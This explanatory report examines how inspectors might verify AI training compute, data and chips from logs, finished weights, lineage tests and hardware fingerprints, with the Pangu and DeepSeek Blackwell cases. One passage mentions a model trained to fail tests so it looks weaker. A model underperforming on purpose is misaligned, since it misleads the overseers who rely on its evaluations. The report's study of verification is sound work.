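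Honest witnesses also have gaps in their knowledge, as Stability's witnesses did about its datasets. An inconsistent answer may come from poor memory, so it is better to treat it as a reason to investigate further than as proof. Managing IP's *Getty v Stability AI* reports that in 2023 the judge found inconsistencies between the evidence of Stability's chief executive and his comments in the media. She sent the claim to trial, where Getty still could not prove it.

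Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or intercept messages without the consent of the state they are spying on. But they often cannot reveal how they learned something, so other states have to trust the claim without being able to check it, as with the American allegation about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips.

### If the developer deletes its files

A suspected developer can alter or delete most of the technical records, including their dates. Git, the most widely used system for recording changes to code, lets programmers give a change any date. It links each change to the previous one through a hash, so altering an old entry changes the hashes of all the later ones. Anyone with an earlier copy could then detect the alteration, but a developer that held every copy could rewrite the whole history.

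The usual reply is that many other people and companies hold copies, and the developer cannot delete them all. How well this works depends on where the copies are:

- If the developer rents chips from a foreign cloud company, that company has invoices and job records, and its own government can demand them.

- If the developer runs its own data centre with imported chips, a foreign manufacturer may know how many it sold and where it delivered them. Smuggled chips weaken this evidence, because the manufacturer's records then end with an intermediary.

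- If one state controls the developer, the data centre and the chip factory, it can order all of them to destroy their files. The number of copies then matters very little, and an inspector would have to rely on defectors or intelligence.

Foreign copies that survive, like archived satellite images, don't show what the chips were used for. An invoice for 10,000 advanced chips over 90 days could disprove a developer's claim that it had used none, but it is equally consistent with running a busy chatbot and with a forbidden training run.

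After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors examined the old operating records of its enrichment plant and questioned people who had worked on the programme. South Africa cooperated, and the inspectors could compare the records with the uranium that remained. An AI training run leaves no similar stock of material to check its logs against.

Missing records could still count against a developer if the rules had required it in advance to keep specific ones. Getty's complaint failed because Getty could not specify what was missing. If an agreement required every large data centre to keep its job schedules for, say, five years, an inspector could identify a gap by its dates, and the gap would itself be a violation regardless of what the chips had been used for at the time.

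## How much can finished weights reveal about the training behind them?

A developer can delete its logs and sell its chips, but it will normally keep the final weights because they were the purpose of the run. The weights do not decay, so an inspector could study them years later.

The inspector first needs a copy of the weights. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and an international agreement could require others to hand theirs over. If a developer only sells online access to a model, outsiders can query the model but cannot read its weights. The weights of a secret model stay with the developer unless someone leaks or steals them.

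### Estimating compute from the number of weights

For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the formula that gave the first estimate for Meta's OPT-175B is usually written as:

C = 6ND

C is the total FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

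Anyone with the file can count N, but the file does not contain D. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists three models with 8 billion weights each:

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Llama 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The three files are about the same size, yet the largest run used 36 times as much compute as the smallest.

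The number of weights, N, can still narrow the range of compute the training might have used. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's notification threshold, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 208 trillion training tokens, nearly six times as many as Qwen3-8B used, while a model with 70 billion weights would need only 24 trillion. A low weight count is therefore fairly good evidence that the run stayed below the threshold, unless the developer trained a larger model and then removed some of its weights.

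Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For them, N in the formula is the number of weights used per token, which an inspector can usually work out from the model's structure. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, so setting N to the full number would overstate its compute 18-fold.

Even people who study published models often have to guess D, the number of training tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares that model's training compute with that of other models and describes the 6ND figures as estimates, not measured totals. For the Qwen3.5 models, it assumes the 36 trillion tokens reported for the earlier Qwen3.

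The formula also leaves out the work of any other model that helped with the training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds 2 FLOP per teacher weight for every token that the teacher scores. If a teacher with 70 billion weights scores every token for a student with 8 billion, the cost per token is:

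(6 × 8 billion) + (2 × 70 billion) = 188 billion FLOP

That is almost four times the 48 billion that 6ND gives for the student alone. The student's file contains none of the teacher's weights, so an inspector could easily miss the difference.

### Estimating compute from performance

An inspector who cannot find D in the file might try to use scaling laws to infer it from the model's performance. These laws are fairly regular curves that describe how errors shrink as models grow and train on more data. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, note that the laws help developers design the best model for a given compute budget.

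One common form of the law is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Developers find A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes. An inspector who measured L and counted N could then solve the equation for D.

Estimates of training compute based on a model's loss are very sensitive to small errors. In 2022, Chinchilla's developers published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, a model with 70 billion weights has a loss of about 1.857 after 15 trillion tokens and 1.875 after half as many. An error of 1 percent in the loss would therefore change the estimate of compute by a factor of about two.

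The values also apply only to one training method and one kind of text. A developer with a better method can reach the same loss with less computation. If that method needed a third as many FLOP, an inspector using the old values would estimate three times the FLOP actually used. Developers often keep such improvements secret, so the inspector may not know which values to use.

Training on another model's outputs causes a similar error. The new model benefits from the computing used to train the older one, possibly at a different company, so it performs better than you would expect from its own training run.

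It may even be possible to improve a model without training it further. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that edited the weights of other models directly. They report that it raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by changing 131,072 of the 800 million weights in that model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. An inspector who judged the small model by that score would wrongly conclude that it had been trained further.

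A developer could also train a model to fail certain tests so that it looks weaker. Performance can therefore justify questioning the developer, but it cannot by itself show that a run broke a compute cap.

### What eigenvalues show about training

Another approach is to look for patterns in the weights themselves instead of testing what the model can do. Most of a model's weights are arranged in matrices, grids of numbers that the model uses to transform one list of numbers into another. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the amounts of stretching are called its singular values. Researchers study the squares of these values, which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the weight matrix W multiplied by its own transpose. If a matrix triples its input in one direction and leaves it unchanged in another, these eigenvalues are 9 and 1.

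Before training, the weights are random and the eigenvalues stay within a predictable range. For a random matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is no larger than n, the singular values lie between:

σ√n × (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n × (1 + √(m/n))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights. For a 512 × 512 matrix with a common choice of starting weights, σ√n equals 1, so the singular values lie between 0 and 2 and the eigenvalues between 0 and 4.

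Training pushes some eigenvalues beyond this range. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, summarise a theory by Martin and Mahoney in which each layer of a model can pass through six phases. At first the layer's eigenvalues look random. A few then move slightly out of the random range, and later some stand well clear of it. The main group then begins to spread out, until the eigenvalues form a long tail with no clear edge. If training goes too far, the layer loses most of its information.

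According to the theory, the tail of a well-trained layer follows a power law:

number of eigenvalues near λ ∝ λ^(−α)

A larger exponent α means a shorter tail. If α is 2, eigenvalues of a given size are four times as common as those twice as large, and if α is 4, they are 16 times as common. A free program called WeightWatcher estimates α from the weights alone. Preen and Smith say that values between 2 and 4 supposedly indicate a well-trained layer, lower values an overfitted one, and higher values an under-trained one that is still close to random. (An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones.) *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) argues that learning is ideal when α is exactly 2.

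Even if the theory is right, α describes how well a layer has learned, not how many FLOP the developer used. Preen and Smith note that training with smaller batches usually moves a layer further through the phases. Hodgkinson and colleagues trace the long tails to three independent causes: correlations in the data, less randomness in the training process, and structure in the model that makes its eigenvectors less random. An inspector who saw a long tail could not tell which of these had produced it.

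It is also doubtful that most layers follow a power law at all. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested eight layers from four image-recognition networks and rejected the power law for six. Five did not fit it well enough, and the sixth was better fitted by a truncated power law, whose tail drops off faster at the far end.

Yet the fitted α for all eight layers was between 2.07 and 3.02, within the range that supposedly indicates good training. One of the networks had clearly overfitted, classifying all its training images correctly but only 55.4 percent of new ones. The layer Thamm and colleagues tested from it had an α of 2.51. They conclude that the exponent is only a rule of thumb for comparing eigenvalue distributions.

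They also found that most of the eigenvalue pattern still looked random after training, and that the learned information seemed concentrated in the largest eigenvalues. In one experiment they adjusted the training so that the weights barely changed. The eigenvalues of the layer they examined stayed almost the same, but the network still classified 50.4 percent of new images correctly, compared with 55.2 percent after ordinary training. An inspector who looked only at those eigenvalues might conclude that the developer had hardly trained the network. Subtracting the starting weights made the effect of training visible, but an inspector would normally have to get those weights from the developer.

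All these networks were image classifiers, so the results may not hold for language models. Some supporters of the theory have also moved away from the simple power law. Mahoney, one of the theory's originators, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Hodgkinson that proposes a truncated power law for weight matrices.

Eigenvalues may be more useful for detecting memorisation. Preen and Smith trained small networks on photographs and tabular data, then tested how easily an attacker could tell which examples had been in the training set. The attacks worked better on networks with a high "stable rank", which roughly measures how many directions a matrix stretches strongly. An inspector could learn something from this about how a model stored its training data, but nothing about how long the training took.

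### Reconstructing the training data

A large model's weights file is too small to hold all the training data, so an inspector can't find D by recovering the data and counting the tokens. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, whereas 15 trillion tokens of English text would take up about 60 TB. Researchers have therefore concentrated on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset.

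*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SELECT, which uses a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The difference between them shows the direction in which the new data moved the weights. For each document in a large public collection, SELECT calculates how training on it would move the original weights. It then picks documents one by one so that their combined effect points in the same direction as the real change.

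They tested this on GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million weights, which they had fine-tuned to classify text. SELECT chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from 10,000, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. The team then trained a new model on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy:

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 categories) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
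| Encyclopedia topics (14 categories) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews (2 categories) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

A second experiment used Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on web text. Its measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.31 with randomly chosen documents, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the real data. For the model with 1 billion weights, SELECT reached 2.61, only slightly better than the 2.63 from simply choosing the documents that the fine-tuned model predicted best.

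These scores show only that SELECT finds useful substitutes for the training data. In the Llama experiment, the documents it chose were hardly more similar to the real training documents than a random selection was. SELECT came closer when the real data was among the documents it could choose from.

The method also assumes that the investigator has the original model and knows how many steps the fine-tuning took. An inspector trying to measure a full training run would have neither, since the model before the run is a set of random numbers and the number of steps is part of what the inspector wants to find out.

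### Recovering the mixture of data

A less ambitious aim is to recover the proportions of different kinds of data, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, do this for fine-tuned models. Their method has four steps:

1. It blends the original and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions. These blends stand in for the checkpoints that the developer never released.
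2. At each blend, it takes sample texts of every kind and calculates how strongly training on each one would pull the weights towards the finished model.
3. It averages the pull for each kind of text. A strong average pull suggests that the kind made up a large share of the training data.
4. It converts the averages into percentages, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network that has learned from fine-tuned models whose mixtures are known.

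The pull of a sample in the second step is:

pull = (−g · v) ÷ |v|

Here v is the direction from the blend to the finished model. The vector g is the direction of weight change that increases the error on the sample fastest, so training would move the weights along −g.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT-base and GPT-2 small, using four datasets with three to ten categories of text. For each dataset they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table gives the average error in each category's share, in percentage points:

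| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Assuming equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with a trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

Membership inference, the main alternative to WARP, is meant to identify individual training examples. Here it was based on how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions for each example. WARP had a lower average error than membership inference when it used a trained network, but for each model, membership inference had the lower error on two of the four datasets. With the fixed formula, WARP had a higher average error than membership inference for BERT-base.

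The blended weights worked better than real checkpoints, which gave errors of 7.4 points for BERT-base and 12.1 for GPT-2 small with a trained network. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training follows a noisier path. If so, an inspector would lose little without the developer's checkpoints, at least for this purpose.

The tests used models that are very small by current standards. BERT-base and GPT-2 small each have somewhat more than 100 million weights, so a model with 70 billion is about 600 times larger. Huang and colleagues leave large language models to future work. The more accurate version of WARP also needs many extra fine-tuned models to learn from, 32 at a time in these tests, which would take far more computation at a larger scale. Like SELECT, WARP needs the original model, so it cannot analyse a training run that started from random weights.

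Other researchers estimate the mixture behind a full training run from the text that a model generates. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, sort this text into categories and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier recognises 80 percent of code and mistakes 10 percent of other text for code. If it labels 24 percent of a model's output as code, the true share p follows from:

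0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, so p = 20 percent

Luo and colleagues evaluate the method on open models whose developers have published the training mixtures. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method that combines the generated text with formulas linking a model's training mixture to its performance. According to the survey, such methods should give a rough profile of a closed model's data. They do not need the weights, but later fine-tuning may change what a model tends to write.

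Knowing the mixture of training data could help an inspector check a developer's description of that data. But the mixture gives only proportions, so it doesn't reveal D, the total number of training tokens. A model trained on 1 trillion tokens could have the same mixture as one trained on 15 trillion.

### The length and date of a run

We found no published method that recovers the total compute or the date of a large training run from the weights alone. Tests exist for a model's ancestry and for the order in which it saw its data, but they serve other purposes. Researchers who need compute figures for many models use other sources. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of AI training, takes token counts from the descriptions, documentation and papers that developers publish with their models. Where a count is missing, it calculates one from other details, such as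 the dataset's size and the number of passes through it.

Researchers have had some success predicting other facts about training from weights. They train a large collection of small networks with known settings, then teach another network to recognise those settings. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) reports good results for training settings, accuracy on new data and the degree of overfitting. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to predict the performance of a standard image network from simple statistics of its weights, but concludes that accurate predictions will need more advanced methods.

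The same approach might in principle work for total compute, but it would need a collection of large models with known training histories. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes that building such collections is expensive and often impractical. Training a hundred models at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would take 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ahmed came closest to reading the length of a run directly from weights. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, the weights of small image networks as plain text. One network had stopped training after three updates, and Claude correctly inferred that the number was about three.

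The clue was a set of running averages that these networks store with their weights. Each average starts at a known value, and by default every update replaces a tenth of it. After k updates, the share of the starting value that remains is:

0.9ᵏ

This leaves 73 percent of the starting value after three updates but only 0.003 percent after 100. The starting value decays like a radioactive isotope, with a half-life of about 6.6 updates, so it can date only the very beginning of a run that may involve thousands or millions of updates. Most large language models do not store such averages.

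Claude was less reliable when Ahmed asked what data the networks had been trained on. It named CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs, for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It also said that a network trained on satellite images had been trained on pictures of animals. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45 percent confidence. He concludes that Claude relied partly on its memory of famous datasets.

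An inspector who can run a model may be able to establish the earliest possible date of its last training. If the model can, without the internet or other outside information, describe an event that nobody could have predicted, some of its training must have taken place after that event. But that training may have been a short round of fine-tuning on top of a much older run. A lack of recent knowledge proves even less, because a developer that secretly trained a model during an agreed pause could make it appear older by using only text from before the pause.

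## Can weights be tied to a parent model, a particular run or a type of chip?

Weights may show what a training run started from, even if they do not show how large the run was. A developer accused of breaking a compute cap might claim that it only fine-tuned an older, permitted model, which usually takes far less computation than training from scratch. An inspector with both sets of weights can check this with a lineage test, which uses statistics to assess whether one model's weights derive from the other's.

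### How a lineage test works

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption, or null hypothesis, that two models are unrelated, meaning that their developers trained them from separate sets of random starting weights. Two models count as unrelated even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. Reordering the units together with their weights doesn't change the model's output, just as reordering the numbers in a sum doesn't change the total. The starting weights are random and ordinary training treats all units alike, so every order is equally likely. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. An unrelated model would match that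 order only by chance.

To compare model A with model B, an inspector would:

1. Measure how similar the weights of A and B are, comparing each unit in A with the unit in the same position in B.
2. Make 99 copies of A and shuffle the hidden units in each. Every copy works exactly like A and was just as likely to result from A's training.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to B.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the models are unrelated:

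p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as A is) ÷ (1 + total number of copies)

If A is more similar to B than all 99 copies are, p is 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence that the models are related. If 49 of the copies are at least as similar to B as A is, p is 0.5, which is no evidence that the models are related.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would require a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also pair each unit in A with a similar unit in B and check how closely the pairs follow the original order. Real layers have thousands of units, but even with only ten, an unrelated model would produce a perfect order about once in 3.6 million attempts.

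Researchers tested 21 models with the same structure as the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The shortcut gave every related pair a p-value below 10^-307, close to the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. For four models unrelated to Llama 2, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

Zhu and colleagues also compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with Llama 2 70B. The p-value was below 10^-307, confirming that the two were related. Two other models with the same structure, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. An inspector who obtained a leaked file could check its origin in the same way.

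A match does not prove that the later training was small. Llemma, one of the related models, was trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The test also doesn't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

### Disguised copies

A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit combines two numbers calculated with separate sets of weights, and a shuffle has to move both sets together. The second version pairs the units of the two models by the first number, then pairs them again by the second, and checks whether the pairings agree.

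This version no longer guarantees an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. It still detected every related pair, and it also worked after the team retrained individual layers of a model from scratch.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the problem of order altogether. Each block of a language model has one matrix that feeds the hidden units and another that combines their outputs. Multiplying the two gives the same product, M, whatever order the units are in. The products from unrelated models still share a pattern along the diagonal, so Thakur and Khoury remove it:

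R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal values, d is the number of rows, and I is a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If a product with two rows has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, the formula subtracts their average from each, leaving 1 and −1. The lineage score is the average similarity between the two models' R matrices. It is close to 1 for most related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

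They tried the score on two sets of models whose ancestry they knew:

| Test set | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Related pairs that scored below an unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 30 | 22 | None |
| GPT-2-style language models | 21 | 24 | None |

A simple comparison of the weights did as well as the new score until Thakur and Khoury disguised the related models. After they shuffled and rescaled the units of the small networks, the simple comparison ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 80 percent of the time, while the new score still made no errors.

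Another test compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Two of its descendants scored above 0.99. A third, CodeLlama, scored only 0.336 because it had much more additional training. All seven unrelated models scored within 0.0004 of zero.

These results are impressive but come from few independent models. The GPT-2-style set used only three original models, each with about 30 million weights. The inspector also has to compare a suspicious score with those of models known to be unrelated. With seven such models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/8, however far the suspicious score is from the others. An attack on the small networks lowered a related model's score to the threshold while reducing performance by only 1.5 percent, though pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 percent.

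Neither method detects distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, models trained this way scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. A developer could use distillation to benefit from a forbidden model without copying any of its weights.

If the developer offers only online access, an inspector has to compare what the models write. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send random prompts to two models and check whether they choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, they identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of their positive results were correct. They did not design the method to catch a developer who deliberately alters the outputs.

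### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

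HonestAGI calculated how widely the weights vary in the attention part of each layer, which relates the words of a text to one another. This gave a profile of each model from first layer to last. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the technology outlet TMTPost, reports a correlation of 0.927 between the profiles of Huawei's model and Qwen. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a larger model instead of training one from scratch. It also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

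Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim the next day. It said Pangu was not based on further training of another company's model and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of shared code but not of shared weights.

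The main weakness of the fingerprint is that it gives a correlation without a p-value, so it doesn't show how likely unrelated models are to match as closely by chance. If weights tend to vary more in deeper layers in many models, the profiles of two unrelated models will correlate strongly. HonestAGI reported that its method worked on several model families, but a correlation of 0.927 is convincing only if unrelated models of similar design score much lower. Shuffling the hidden units can't provide that comparison, because it doesn't change how widely the weights vary.

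A pattern shared across model families can be misleading evidence of ancestry. Thakur and Khoury found that the diagonal pattern they remove was strong in all six families of language models they examined, and that judging ancestry by this pattern alone was less accurate than guessing.

The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's paper has disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remains. Other researchers could examine the claim with a stronger method, because the weights of both models are public and the second test by Zhu and colleagues can compare models with different structures. If Pangu did inherit weights from Qwen, part of the training behind it took place at Alibaba, which would also affect Huawei's statement about its chips.

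### The order of the training data

The training data a model has memorized can also link it to a particular run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the tendency of language models to memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. Later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier, much as new writing covers the erased text on a palimpsest, a reused parchment.

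The test needs a list of the training examples in the order the run used them. The investigator takes a large sample from the list and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text. If the model came from that run, later examples should tend to have slightly higher probabilities. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no such trend.

The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, but a large sample can make it clear. Its approximate distance from zero, in standard deviations, is:

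z = r × √n

Here r is the correlation and n is the number of examples. If r is 0.01, 10,000 examples give a z of 1, which often happens by chance. A million examples give a z of 10, which would happen by chance about once in 10^23 trials.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose data order is available. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

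The test also revealed a probable error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. According to the documentation, the developers had removed duplicate texts from its training data. But the model's memorization matched the order of texts in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60. An inspector could use the same approach to check a developer's account of its training data, and would learn more from it than from the proportions of different kinds of text.

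The inspector can do this by querying the model, without access to its weights. If the model returns text without probabilities, the inspector can estimate the probabilities from its answers. Working from text the model has already written is harder. One method needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but someone has to repeat the last part of training with the data in a different order.

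The ordered list is harder to get, because usually only the developer has it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. But a dishonest developer could sort the texts by how well its model has memorized them and present the result as the training order. The p-value is therefore meaningful only if the developer can prove that it fixed the order before training. Even a genuine list doesn't show when the run took place.

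### Chips that serve a model

Several studies have used a finished model's answers to identify the chips running it, but not the chips that trained it. The method works because computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them affects the last digits. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 produces 0.99999994 and an H100 produces 0.99999905. Over billions of operations, such differences can change a word in the model's reply.

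In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2025), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues look for these differences in the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Wimbauer and colleagues need only the text of the model's replies. Their method's accuracy depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

| Study | Evidence | What the researchers identified | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy achieved |
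|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Probabilities from a known model | One of 18 combinations of chip, number format and software | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probabilities from an unfamiliar model | One of four number formats | 25% | 22.7–60.3% |
| Wimbauer and colleagues | Text from a known model, temperature zero | One of three chips | 33% | 100% |
| Wimbauer and colleagues | Text from a known model, higher temperatures | One of three chips | 33% | 58–78% on average |

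In simpler tests with a known model, Zhang and colleagues distinguished two types of chip with 100 percent accuracy. They could not tell apart two older Nvidia chips with very similar designs.

At temperature zero, the same system gives the same answers each time, so the program only had to recognise answers from systems it already knew to get a perfect score. Wimbauer and colleagues note that the method may fail if a company uses a private system that the investigator cannot reproduce.

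These fingerprints also change when someone moves the model to different chips. If a developer trained a model on Blackwell chips and then served it on H100s, its answers would carry the H100's fingerprint. The fingerprints could help an inspector check which chips a developer is using now, but not which it used for a past training run.

### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

By December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The sources said that the chips first went into data centres in countries that permitted their sale, and that the equipment was dismantled after an inspection and shipped to China.

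In February 2026 the senior Trump administration official made the same accusation and predicted that DeepSeek would remove the "technical indicators". PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access to its new V4 AI model* identifies the model as DeepSeek V4. The official did not say what the indicators were. They could have been settings in the published software, statements in the documentation or patterns in the weights.

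News organisations interpreted the remark differently. Exame's *DeepSeek usou chip Blackwell, banido da China pelos EUA, para treinar futura IA* (2026) took it to mean that DeepSeek might omit Blackwell chips from the model's technical description. A German article, *Droht KI-Aktien der nächste Kursrutsch*, reported a suspicion that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have used Huawei chips.

According to Reuters, Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the US Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to export controls in general. Exame reports that Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry said she was unaware of the case.

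Technical evidence appeared only after DeepSeek had released the model. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. He reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain patterns that match Blackwell chips, and that earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation.

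The patterns come from the random starting weights. Training changes most of these, but some survive unaltered, such as weights for symbols that never occurred in the training data. Others keep a faint resemblance to their starting values. Kasanmascheff explains how the patterns can reveal the chip in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The software generates the starting weights from a number called a seed and divides the work among the chip's processing units. In a simplified example with 48 workers, one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same values go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who recovers both the seed and the arrangement can work out the chip's layout.

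DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. A search that large will produce some close matches by chance, so he checked the results on weights he had left out of it. He estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations from the average, while the best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations away.

He then tried to recreate the starting weights on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he selected. A Hopper H100 could not reproduce them, but it did reproduce the surviving starting weights of the older DeepSeek-V3. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented Blackwell system reproduced all 13 rows he tested.

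The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the other five models, the pattern could also have come from an AMD MI300X chip with about half its processing units switched off. DePue tested one and found that it could produce the same layout. A developer would need an unusual reason to configure its chips this way, but the weights alone do not rule it out.

Even a perfect match identifies only the type of chip that created the starting weights. DePue says the match is evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips also did the training. A developer could create the weights on one machine and train them on another. The pattern also doesn't show how many chips were used or where they were. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that a Chinese company might have used Blackwells remotely in a foreign data centre. The findings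 therefore don't confirm the smuggling or the Inner Mongolian site.

Outside checks are still limited. Soha reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the results, but DePue did not name them. DePue published his code, but an analysis two days later found that the public files lacked data for two of the six models and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

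Nobody has shown that these patterns were the "technical indicators" the official meant. If they were, DeepSeek did not remove all of them. Other developers can now avoid leaving the same evidence by creating their starting weights on a different type of processor.

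## Could a lasting trace be built in?

The pattern that pointed to Blackwell chips survived in DeepSeek's weights by accident. An agreement could instead require data centres to create evidence deliberately, in a form that developers cannot secretly change. Shavit proposed such a system in 2023. Chips would occasionally save copies of the weights they were working on, developers would keep enough information to explain each copy, and governments would track who owned the chips.

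### Weight snapshots

The proposal changes the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to do the following:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly pauses the chip. If developers could predict the moment, they could swap in innocent weights just before it.
2. The firmware copies the chip's piece of the weights to the developer's own storage. This copy is a weight snapshot.
3. The firmware calculates a hash of the snapshot. It either saves the hash in permanent memory that no other software can write to, or sends it to a server the inspector trusts and waits for confirmation before the chip resumes work.
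4. Later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the developer for the matching snapshot. The developer cannot substitute another file, because its hash would be different.

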